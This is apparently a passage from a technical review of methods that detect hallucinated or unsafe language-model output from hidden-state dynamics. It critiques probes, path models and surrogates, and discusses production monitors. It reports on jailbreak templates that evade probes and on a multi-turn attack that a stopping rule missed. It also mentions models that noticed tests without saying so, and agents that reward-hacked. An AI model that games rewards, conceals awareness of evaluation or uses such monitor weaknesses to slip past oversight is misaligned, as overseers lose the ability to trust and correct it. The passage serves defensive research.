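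Other researchers have found cruder cues that distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones in HaluEval's question-answering part. *Chainpoll* (2023) left this part out of its tests because hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and correct ones 14. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.970, and *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached 0.98 with a baseline that used only the answers' wording. These figures don't carry over directly to the summaries, because Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to make hallucinated summaries only about five words longer than the correct ones. Still, a baseline based on length and word counts would take little compute, and Wilson and Akrout don't report one.

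Wilson and Akrout compare their method with SelfCheckGPT on WikiBio. SelfCheckGPT has the language model write 20 more passages on the same subject and checks whether they support each sentence. Wilson and Akrout's method averaged an area under the precision-recall curve of 83.4 over the five embedding models for finding inaccurate sentences, compared with 82.0 for the SelfCheckGPT baseline and 73.0 for random guessing.

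That baseline is the weakest of five variants on this measure. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), two other variants scored 92.5 and 93.4. The better one used a large commercial model as the checker, but *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) later got 92.9 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The gap is wider for finding accurate sentences, where Wilson and Akrout's method averaged 39.5 and the best original variant scored 67.1. The Mistral version of the new method slightly beat that variant, 54.1 to 53.2, at finding serious errors in passages that weren't entirely invented, though it was tested on only 32 passages. The new method takes less compute because it needs no extra samples. But flagging sentences by their least likely token, using GPT-3's own probabilities, needs none either and scored 87.5, above all five versions of the new method.

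The FELM comparison depends on how the threshold was chosen. The paper reports F1, which combines precision and recall, and balanced accuracy, each at the threshold that maximizes it, and mentions no separate data for choosing thresholds. On the 100 test entries, the Llama-3 version had slightly higher balanced accuracy than a March 2023 version of GPT-4, 68.4 to 67.1. GPT-4 answered directly and had no threshold to tune, so this lead could come entirely from the tuning. GPT-4 had the better F1, 48.3 against 44.8 for the best embedding model. The precision-recall figures on WikiBio don't depend on a threshold, so they don't have this problem.

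### Safety benchmarks

In August 2026 Wilson and Akrout, with Olivera Kotevska, applied the method to safety in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*. They fit four matrices, for safe and unsafe prompts and for safe and unsafe responses. The score has the same form as before, but each square root now covers the squared errors on both the prompt and the response:

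$$\Delta\mathcal E = \sqrt{S_u^{\mathrm{resp}} + S_u^{\mathrm{prompt}}} - \sqrt{S_s^{\mathrm{resp}} + S_s^{\mathrm{prompt}}}.$$

Here $S_u$ and $S_s$ are the sums of squared errors under the unsafe and safe models. The table gives F1 for texts of all lengths, first with the response alone and then with the prompt added.

| Embedding model | Aegis 2.0 | Synthetic CoT | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
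| Qwen3-Embed | 72.9 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 83.2 | 80.0 → 80.0 |
| Mistral | 67.5 → 67.5 | 79.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 78.2 |
| Llama-3 | 72.1 → 73.8 | 83.0 → 83.7 | 77.7 → 78.7 |

The best result on Aegis was 77.0, from Llama-3 on responses of at least 150 tokens. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson compare it with 86.8 for a guard model, a language model that Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, trained to flag unsafe text. That is the guard model's score on prompts, but it scored nearly the same on responses (86.6). It was also tested on a different set, with 1,984 samples of all lengths instead of about 12,000, so the gap of 10 to 13 points is only approximate.

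The method involves fitting matrices to labelled safe and unsafe texts from the same dataset. This is training, although Akrout and colleagues argue that their method compares well because it needs no task-specific training. The fitting does take much less computation than tuning a language model.

Style may also help a classifier on Aegis. Mistral-7B wrote most of the responses but rarely refused harmful requests, so Ghosh and colleagues used Gemma-2-27B to write 5,200 refusals. These refusals make up 30% of all prompt-response pairs and count as safe. A classifier that only recognised Gemma's style would get many of them right.

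Adding the prompt helped in six of nine comparisons, by at most 1.7 points. Akrout and colleagues say this lets the method catch unsafe interactions, such as an assistant wrongly granting a refund to a customer who reports a missing parcel. Each message looks harmless by itself. But the score adds the prompt error to the response error, so if the safe model predicts both messages better, its total is also smaller and the score is positive, which favours "safe". To detect the wrongful refund, the embedding model would have to read the prompt before embedding the response, so that the response vectors depended on both.

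They attribute Llama-3's gain on Aegis to its causal design, in which each token attends only to earlier ones. That explanation is doubtful because Qwen3-Embed also has a decoder design, and its F1 fell when they added the prompt. Also, if they reused the Llama-3 set-up from the hallucination study, the wrapper had removed the causal restriction.

The Synthetic CoT results are hard to interpret. The paper describes the dataset as harmful requests paired with responses that reason about the danger and then refuse, so it is unclear what an unsafe response would be. F1 fell sharply, to between 55 and 67, for responses of at least 100 tokens. The paper attributes this drop to the small number of such responses among the 710 test samples.

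BeaverTails avoids mixed authorship because a single model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all the responses. The study's highest F1, 86.7, comes from this dataset's responses of at least 150 tokens, and is close to the 87.3 quoted for a trained moderation model. But F1 depends heavily on how common unsafe texts are. If the F1, recall and accuracy in the tables come from the same threshold, about 55% of all the test texts and 68% of the long ones were unsafe. Labelling every text unsafe would then give an F1 of about 71 overall and 81 on long texts. Most of the apparent improvement with length, from 80.0 to 86.7, comes from the higher share of unsafe texts among long responses.

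### Discriminability

In July 2026 Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, set out a theory of when the score should work. They assume that correct text follows

$$z_{k+1} = A_cz_k + \xi_k,$$

where the noise $\xi_k$ is Gaussian and independent from token to token, and that hallucinated text follows the same kind of rule with $A_h$ and its own noise. They also assume that both matrices are stable, so each process settles into a stationary distribution, in which the probabilities no longer change from token to token.

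The central quantity is the dynamical discriminability,

$$\delta^2 = \mathbb E\,\|P(A_c - A_h)z_k\|^2,$$

which is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on correct text. It is large if the matrices disagree in directions that the text often visits. A disagreement in directions that the text never visits adds nothing.

The simplest case has one coordinate, with noise of mean zero and variance $s$:

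$$\text{correct: } x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + \xi_k, \qquad \text{hallucinated: } x_{k+1} = -0.5\,x_k + \xi_k.$$

In both cases the stationary variance $v$ satisfies $v = 0.25v + s$, so $v = 4s/3$. A single value has the same distribution in both classes, so it gives no information about its class. The two predictions, $0.5x_k$ and $-0.5x_k$, differ by $x_k$, so $\delta^2 = v = 4s/3$. On correct text, the right model has a mean squared error of $s$ and the wrong one has $s + 4s/3 = 7s/3$.

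Here the summed squared errors differ by $2\sum_k x_kx_{k+1}$. With a threshold of zero, the method just checks whether neighbouring values tend to have the same sign.

### The accuracy floor

Akrout and Wilson's first theorem concerns classifiers that use only the distribution of single vectors. If the two classes are equally common, the error of any such classifier is at least

$$\tfrac12(1 - d),$$

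where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They also prove that $d$ can be arbitrarily small even when the matrices are very different. In the scalar example $d$ is 0, so the error is at least 50%.

This floor applies to a classifier that sees one token, but the paper goes too far in describing it as a floor for any classifier that ignores the dynamics, because a classifier can ignore order and still use the whole text. In the scalar example, neighbouring values tend to cancel in hallucinated text and reinforce each other in correct text, so the average over a long text has nine times the variance if the text is correct. Checking only whether that average is far from zero would classify about 74% of long texts correctly.

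If the single-token distributions differ even slightly, pooling works better still. Suppose the class averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart along some direction and the tokens are independent. One token then gives 54% accuracy, 100 tokens give 84%, and 400 give 98%.

The residual score may be a roundabout way of doing this. If each token's vector were an independent draw around its class average, and the added functions included a constant, each matrix would learn to predict its class's average. Comparing the errors would then amount to choosing the class with the nearer average, and the dynamics would not affect the result. Wilson and Akrout show that the two leading directions barely separate the classes one token at a time, but they don't test a classifier that averages all 500 directions over the text. Shuffling the tokens' vectors before fitting, as Harrasse and colleagues did with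 sentences, would also show how much the order matters.

### Exponential decay with length

The second theorem states that the residual score's error falls exponentially with the number of tokens, provided that the wrong model has the larger expected error. For noise with mean zero, the number of tokens needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\delta^4}\,\log\frac1\varepsilon,$$

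where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the noise in any direction. Doubling $\delta^2$ cuts the required length to a quarter.

In the scalar example, one pair of neighbouring values gives the right class two-thirds of the time. A standard bound limits the error to 5.2% after 20 pairs and 0.2% after 50, even though the right model explains only 25% of the variance in the next value. With coefficients of 0.1 and −0.1, it would explain only 1%, but the error would still fall below 1% after 1,000 pairs. High classification accuracy is therefore no evidence that either matrix predicts the text's hidden states accurately.

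The assumptions fit real text poorly. Akrout and Wilson check the noise by plotting the errors along the three leading directions. These errors look Gaussian, but the plots don't show whether errors at successive tokens are independent. The Gaussian assumption also can't hold exactly for the added polynomial terms, because if a coordinate has Gaussian noise, the noise in its square is not Gaussian and depends on the coordinate's current value.

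A more serious problem is that the theory gives every text in a class the same matrix and noise. Real texts differ in topic and style, and these differences persist throughout a text. If a safe text about weapons is misclassified because it resembles unsafe text throughout, reading more of it won't correct the error.

The safety results suggest that this happens. According to the theory, the gap between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations, should grow with the square root of text length. If the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread in both classes, the BeaverTails tables imply a gap of about 1.5 to 1.7 for all three embedding models, both on texts of all lengths and on texts of at least 150 tokens. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson report that their ROC curves improve with length on this dataset, but the tables show little improvement. On HaluEval the gap grows as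 predicted, which fits a difference in authorship, because that leaves traces in every sentence.

### Transfer between embedding models

Wilson and Akrout also fitted matrices to one embedding model's vectors and applied them to another's. The two models' coordinates don't correspond, so there is little reason to expect this to work, and it mostly didn't. On HaluEval, balanced accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 63.0%. The highest score came from fitting on Qwen3-Embed and testing on F2LLM, while the reverse gave 50.5%.

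The third theorem is meant to explain the successes. It assumes that a matrix $T$ approximately converts the first model's vectors into the second's. If the conversion is exact, the discriminability after transfer is, according to the theorem, at least $\delta^2$ times the square of $T$'s smallest singular value.

The theorem can't be right as stated. Suppose there are two coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.01, and $A_c - A_h$ is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, so $\delta^2 = 1$. Let $T$ swap the coordinates. Its singular values are both 1, so the theorem implies a discriminability of at least 1 after transfer. But the matrices now differ only along the coordinate with variance 0.01, so the actual discriminability is 0.01. The proof uses differences that $T$ has already converted into the new coordinates, whereas the experiment applies the old matrices directly.

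### Scoring a partial response

The score is a running sum, so software could compute it after every token, using only the tokens written so far, and raise an alarm before the response ends. None of the three papers tests whether such an alarm would come before the unsafe passage. With Jina-v5-Nano, or with Llama-3 in its wrapper, every new token changes the earlier vectors, so the software would have to embed the whole text again after each one.

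The matrices predict only the next token's vector. Using them to forecast further ahead wouldn't help much, because with stable matrices both forecasts settle towards fixed values. A warning would therefore work only if responses that start out resembling unsafe text usually become unsafe. In Wilson and Akrout's WikiBio example, the score rises and falls as the text moves between accurate and hallucinated sentences, so the score for one sentence may reveal little about the next.

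The test closest to a forecast in these studies uses only the prompt, which is available before the model writes anything. On BeaverTails, with texts of all lengths, its accuracy was 71.0% with Qwen3-Embed, 66.2% with Llama-3 and 62.4% with Mistral. Always answering "unsafe" would be right about 55% of the time. Prompts clearly contain some information about whether the exchange will be unsafe, but an ordinary text classifier could use it too. A proper test would score the first 10, 20 and 50 tokens of each response, set the threshold on separate data, and compare the result with a classifier that reads the same prompt and opening words.

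## Early warning without a dynamics model

A plain classifier is a tougher rival for a surrogate than it may seem. Suppose a linear surrogate with matrix $A$ starts from the reduced state $U^{\top}h_t$, runs $n$ steps ahead and passes the result to a linear safety readout $w$. Its forecast is

$$\hat s_{t+n} = w^{\top}A^nU^{\top}h_t = v^{\top}h_t, \qquad v = U(A^{\top})^nw.$$

The rollout reduces to a weighted sum of the current hidden state's coordinates, which is what a linear probe computes. With enough labelled examples, a probe trained directly on what happened $n$ steps later should predict at least as well at that horizon, because the surrogate's $v$ is one of the weight vectors the probe can learn.

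The surrogate is most likely to help when labelled unsafe examples are scarce, because it can learn $A$ from ordinary, unlabelled conversations. The algebra above does not apply to surrogates that switch between rules or use nonlinear functions, but the natural comparison for those is a nonlinear classifier of the same state.

### One state at the end of the prompt

The last prompt token's hidden state is available before the model writes anything, so a probe on it gives the longest possible warning within a single reply. The safety system SafeSwitch uses such a probe to decide when to activate a second component that can make the model refuse.

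Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested probes of this type on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Doda trained the probes only on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both as written and wrapped in jailbreak templates. The harmless test prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe questions on sensitive-sounding subjects. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged.

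| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Harmful, in a jailbreak | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but raise false-alarm rates, which are already high. Making the probe 16 times wider raised jailbreak detection to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed it on Mistral and lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo3.

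These probes forecast the model's behaviour only indirectly, because their labels indicate whether the request is harmful, not whether the model answers it. An alarm about a request the model would have refused anyway is of little use. Forecasting behaviour directly requires labels taken from the model's replies.

### Evidence from every layer

A single layer may miss part of the signal. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) examines the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer, using nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. At each layer, Sim and Park computed three margins, which measure how far the state lies on the safe or unsafe side. The first is based on distance to the average safe and unsafe states, the second on distance to the nearest labelled examples, and the third on a linear probe. They summarised each of the three series of margins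 in 13 numbers and fed all 39 to a logistic regression. Their labels, like Doda's, describe the prompt.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Class averages, all layers | 0.911 |
| Best single-layer probe | 0.941 |
| LSTM on changes between layers | 0.945 |
| Linear probes, all layers | 0.954 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 |

Geometry-Lite improves only slightly on the best single-layer probe overall, but the gain is larger at the low false-positive rates where a deployed monitor would operate. It caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts at a 3% false-positive rate and 6.4 points more at 5%. On the three hardest benchmarks, every method's AUROC fell by roughly 0.07, and Geometry-Lite's lead at the 5% rate shrank to 4.9 points.

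Of the 39 numbers, the ones describing where the margins lay accounted for most of the predictive performance. Adding the ones describing how the margins changed from layer to layer improved AUROC little, though it sometimes helped catch a few more unsafe prompts on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is the most relevant finding for anyone fitting surrogates across layers, because such surrogates model these changes.

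The LSTM, a small network with a memory, takes the changes between layers as input, in order. Adding up these changes gives each layer's position relative to the start, so the LSTM had information about both position and motion. Its slightly lower score therefore doesn't cleanly measure how useful motion is on its own.

Sim and Park also left one benchmark at a time out of the training data and tested on it. The trained linear boundaries separated the classes better on familiar data, but distances to the class averages were more reliable on the hardest unseen benchmarks. The readout with the best ordinary test score may therefore be the wrong choice for detecting new attacks.

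### A path through the prompt

In 279 of the jailbreaks that Doda's probes missed, Doda could locate the original harmful request inside the template and run the same probe on those tokens. The probe fired in every case, but the signal had faded by the last token.

Raising the alarm whenever the probe fires on any token flagged every jailbreak but also every XSTest prompt, so that rule doesn't work. Averaging over tokens isn't clearly an improvement, since *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for attacks in text and images, got better results from the last token than from an average in three of four settings.

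Doda instead reduced the hidden states to 64 principal components and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each has two regimes with fixed switching probabilities, and each regime generates states from its own bell-shaped cloud. The score for a new prompt of $T$ tokens is

$$s = \frac1T\left[\log p_{\mathrm{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\mathrm{benign}}(z_{1:T})\right].$$

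Doda chose the alarm threshold using only the plainly worded training prompts. The table compares the original probe with the path model, in per cent.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 → 98.1 | 23.0 → 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9 → 97.0 | 32.5 → 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6 → 97.0 | 36.0 → 6.0 |

The path model improved both columns on all three models, and caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the probes had missed.

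The design resembles Wilson and Akrout's differential residual score, which also compares how well two fitted models suit a text. But the design's only dynamics are in a two-by-two table of switching probabilities. A hidden Markov model of this kind is a switching linear system with all its matrices set to zero, so within a regime the next state doesn't depend on the current one. As with the residual score, much of the success may come from pooling evidence over many tokens rather than from their order.

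The path model might also be reacting to the jailbreak templates rather than the requests inside them. The XSTest prompts have no such templates, so they don't test for this. If the harmful training prompts are more spread out than the harmless ones, anything unfamiliar will look harmful to the model. Suppose one coordinate has mean 0 in both classes, with a variance of 1 in the harmless prompts and 2 in the harmful ones. A value of 5 is far outside both, but it is about 370 times as likely under the harmful model. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show whether the model is reacting to the templates. Doda offers the model as a diagnostic tool, not as a detector ready for deployment.

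### The first tokens of the reply

Waiting until the model starts to answer gives slightly less warning, but the opening tokens provide evidence of what the model is doing. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* labels each case by whether the jailbreak succeeded and computes a margin at each step. The margin is the average of the ten highest next-token scores among tokens from compliant phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", minus the same average for refusal phrases, such as "I can't". It requires no training or access to hidden states.

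The experiment tested three kinds of attack on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations. The models always chose the most likely token, so each request had only one possible continuation. The table gives the AUROC for predicting attack success, first over all 720 cases together and then averaged over the 12 combinations.

| Predictor | All cases pooled | Average of 12 |
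|---|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin over five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| First token at which refusal leads | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The pooled figures overstate the method's performance because success rates ranged from 5% to 80% between combinations, so a predictor can raise its score just by identifying the model or attack. Within a combination, using five tokens of output barely improved prediction over the margin available before the model wrote anything. The right-hand column also overstates performance, because the paper orients each combination's AUROC so that a higher value means better separation. For Qwen under a suffix attack called GCG, the five-token average scored 0.550, close to chance.

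The paper also tests a rule that stops the reply and substitutes a refusal if refusal phrases haven't taken the lead within five tokens. The rule cut the average success rate of the three attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. However, it did not change the success rate of the attack that manipulates the model over several turns on any of the four models.

The rule never stopped an answer to a plain harmless question, but it stopped 46% of answers to harmless requests written in an attack's format, so it responds partly to the format. This fell to 12.6% when the rule also required a sign of harm before generation. Doda's path model may have the same problem of responding to format.

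The zero for plain questions is odd, because a helpful answer shouldn't lean towards refusal, and the rule as described should therefore stop it. If the rule stopped none of these answers, refusal phrases must have taken the lead within five tokens in all of them, so a negative margin can't simply mean that the model is refusing. The method splits phrases into single tokens and ignores their order, so common word fragments may be affecting the score.

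Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* reports a higher AUROC using hidden states over a similar window. The detector averages the states of the first eight reply tokens in Llama-3.2-1B and compares that average's distances to labelled refusals and labelled harmful answers. The AUROC was 0.960, but the test set contained only 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals. The reported accuracy was 88.3%, lower than the 94.2% that always predicting a refusal would have achieved. Together with the reported F1 of 0.481, that accuracy implies that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 refusals.

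The detector was also barely forecasting, because Xu generated and labelled only the opening of each reply. The detector and the label therefore drew on nearly the same text. A reader can often recognise a refusal from eight tokens too.

### Warnings about a whole model

Trajectories can also give warning about a model in training. In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) record hidden states just before each reply in scripted dialogues. Some dialogues are harmless, some are jailbreaks, and some are the same jailbreaks with every reply replaced by a refusal. At each step, they measure the angle between the trajectory's direction and the direction leading away from the region that harmless dialogues occupy. The model's safety score depends on how much the distributions of these angles differ between the kinds of dialogue.

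Across more than 40 models, the resulting ranking agreed closely with one from red-teaming, in which testers attack each model and judge its answers. Lin and colleagues report that the method used less than 1% of the tokens and running time that red-teaming needed. The token comparison favors the method because it counts a full pass over an example as one token.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned one base model many times, towards safer or more harmful answers, and checked whether the hidden-state measure changed before the behaviour did. In training towards safety, one version of the measure changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 steps. It changed before the rate of unsafe answers in 45% of runs and after it in 48%. In training towards harmful answers, about 76% of runs showed a lag between the measure and behaviour. They call the measure a robust early-warning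 signal, but the evidence is much stronger for refusals than for unsafe answers. The measure describes a model's general condition and can't be used to identify a dangerous conversation.

### A guaranteed lower bound on the time to failure

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how many times a model can answer a prompt before it gives an unsafe answer, without using hidden-state dynamics. For each prompt $X$, the method computes a lower bound $\hat L(X)$ that $T$ should usually meet or exceed, where $T$ is the position of the first answer that an automatic checker judges unsafe.

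For example, if each answer to a prompt is independently unsafe with probability 1%, the chance that the first ten are all safe is $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%. The best 90% lower bound for that prompt is therefore 11. With a probability of one in a million, it would be about 105,000. Nobody can afford to sample that many answers for every prompt, so most of the data will consist of prompts that never produced an unsafe answer before the sampling stopped. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most patients are still alive, and the method borrows from their survival analysis:

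1. A regression model learns to predict low, middle and high values of $T$ from the prompt. It doesn't need to be accurate.
2. For each of $m$ new calibration prompts, the researcher fixes a maximum number of answers $C$ before sampling any. It may depend on the prompt but not on the answers.
3. For each candidate set of bounds, only prompts with $C$ at least as large as their bound can show whether the bound fails. The method counts the failures and weights each by $1/p$, where $p$ was the chance of giving that prompt a large enough $C$.
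4. It chooses the highest bounds for which the estimated failure rate, and that of every lower candidate, stays within the permitted rate $\alpha$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the bounds then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(T \ge \hat L(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{m}\log\frac1\delta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest possible weight. The last term can be substantial. With 10,000 calibration prompts, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the guaranteed rate is about 86% if $\gamma = 1$ but only 68% if $\gamma = 10$. Davidov and colleagues therefore design the sampling budget to keep the weights small.

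Like conformal prediction, on which it builds, the method gives a guarantee that holds only on average over prompts drawn independently from one distribution. A bound can also be uninformative, since a bound of 1 always holds.

The method allows successive answers to the same prompt to depend on one another in any way, so in principle it could be applied to a conversation. Each attempt would be a dialogue turn, with $X$ as the opening message, and the bound would give the number of turns likely to pass before the first unsafe reply. This forecast would come with a guarantee, provided that future users behaved like those in the calibration data.

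### Monitors in production

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026 and that is a demanding baseline for low-compute methods. After each of Claude's replies, software adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. The conversation is already in the KV cache, so the assessment needs only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

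This monitor runs after the reply, so it doesn't forecast that reply. But an operator could copy the cache halfway through a reply and ask the same question at that point. The cache and the newest token form a complete state, which small surrogates lack, and the large model would serve as the readout. A surrogate would have to predict better than this method, or nearly as well with much less computation.

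*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic also now runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for interest in these monitors is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

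*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translation method. One language model turns a hidden state into a written description, a second tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases where the model had detected a test but its output did not mention it. The method describes the current hidden state but does not predict the next one.

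Simple probes can also help in long tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a task's reward without doing the work, in 50% to 96% of runs by three large open models on agent benchmarks. Its probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning. The probes also work in real time, so an operator could pause a run while the model is still cheating. In a task that lasts hours, detecting the first bad step soon after it happens may be as useful as forecasting it.

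### The comparison a surrogate must win

A fair test would give the surrogate and the competing methods the same hidden states from the same model, taken at the same point before the unsafe behaviour. Researchers would use separate data to set each method's threshold so that all the methods had the same false-positive rate, such as 1%. They would then test the methods on the same unseen conversations, including types of attack absent from all the training data, and measure the share of unsafe replies that each method predicted 10, 50 or 200 tokens ahead.

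The test should compare the surrogate with a probe trained separately for each warning time, a path model like Doda's, and the readout applied to the current state, which amounts to predicting no change. It should also vary the number of labelled unsafe examples, because the surrogate is most likely to outperform these baselines when there are few. A surrogate that did better than them with 50 examples but worse with 5,000 would still be useful against a new kind of attack, for which few labelled examples exist.

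By standard formulas, such a test needs about 1,250 unsafe cases per method to reliably distinguish detection rates of 70% and 75%, or fewer if every method scores the same cases. Xu's test set had 14 unsafe cases, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* had 285 successful jailbreaks across all its combinations.

None of the surrogate studies described here includes this comparison. Carson and Reisizadeh compared their belief-shift forecast with a linear rule and a recurrent network, but not with a probe on the same states. Wilson and Akrout compared their residual score mainly with other groups' published results, and they scored finished texts.

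Sim and Park came closest, testing static probes and the LSTM on the same models and prompts. They also examined performance at fixed false-positive rates and on unseen benchmarks. But the LSTM classifies trajectories without predicting their next state, and every method reads the prompt at the same moment. Extending their experiment would require recording hidden states during the reply, labelling them by what the model went on to write, and adding a surrogate to the comparison.

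## When the surrogate stops matching the model

A surrogate that performed best in such a comparison could still fail in use, because it depends on the conversations in its recordings and on the exact weights of the model that produced the recordings. Both can change.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran an early controlled test of how new data can affect the match between a surrogate and its model. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The models were always right on bracket patterns from the training data with the bracket types changed, almost always right on new patterns, and right about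 75% of the time on patterns with deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first used a singular value decomposition to keep only the leading directions of the vectors that attention compares. The second replaced each of these vectors with the nearest of a few typical ones. They computed the first two from 1,000 training sequences. The third needed no data and put all the attention on the single best match.

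With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the two often disagreed even though the original was still almost perfect, so the simplification made the original look less capable than it was. The best-match simplification tracked the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and so made the original look more capable than it was.

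The leading directions captured whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but not the exact depth, so the simplified model often attended to a bracket at the wrong depth. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model may represent greater depths in additional directions, which are lost when the simplification is fitted to shallower sequences. DMD's truncation has the same weakness when researchers fit it to ordinary conversations. Adding attacks to the recordings would help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that an important feature may account for little variance even in data that include it.

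They also trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for whitespace and keywords. It was largest for a head that seems to copy earlier text, where agreement on repeated names was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap.

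These models were small, and the simplifications changed how attention works rather than predicting the next hidden state, as a surrogate would. The sizes of the gaps are therefore weak evidence of how large a surrogate's errors would be.

### Replacement models

Later work has tested surrogates inside larger language models. A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Swapping a model's MLPs for transcoders produces a replacement model whose workings are easier to trace.

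Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with an 18-layer language model in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), leaving attention unchanged. Their largest replacement had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. The choice of prompts probably affects the agreement rate a great deal. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, measured on the study's own task prompts.

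Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders on hidden states from the original model. But in the replacement model, each layer receives states that contain the errors of earlier layers, and these errors can compound, as they can in a rollout of a model trained for one-step prediction.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They trained some transcoders on the original model's states and others on states containing earlier errors, then ran each kind under both conditions. The table gives the increase in the model's prediction loss from 2.71, its value before any replacement.

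| Training states | Run on original states | Run on states with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| With errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

An increase of 2.9 means that the model gives the right token, on (geometric) average, about 1/18 as much probability. The transcoders trained on states with errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, so they did badly when those mistakes were absent. Jacobs and colleagues greatly improved their vision surrogate by training it on rollouts, but the transcoder results suggest that a surrogate trained mainly on long rollouts might do worse just after it restarts from a true state.

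Bushnaq and colleagues' own method was steadier, with increases of 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. It splits the model's weight matrices into simple parts and runs only those that matter for the current input. A small surrogate saves computation by leaving out the model's weights, so it can't use this approach.

The effect of substituting a surrogate also depends on which layers it replaces. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer's performance stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only late layers, but deteriorated when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

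For their perturbation tests, Ameisen and colleagues corrected the replacement model on each prompt by adding its errors back as constants and freezing the attention patterns, so its states matched the original model's exactly. They then made the same change to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is normalised by the squared size of the true effect, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36, so most of the error was in the effect's direction rather than its size.

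Over further layers, the predicted direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its predicted size could be badly wrong, especially with larger sets of features. Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention in the original model, so the test leaves out any effect of a change through attention. In a coarser test on 20 prompts, they switched off features one at a time in the original model. The effects on later features had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effects the replacement model implied.

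Matching outputs are weak evidence of matching mechanisms, even between complete language models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compared eleven models and found that those that gave the same answer often differed in which parts of the input mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the "proxy fidelity problem" as an open problem.

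### Two nearly tied tokens

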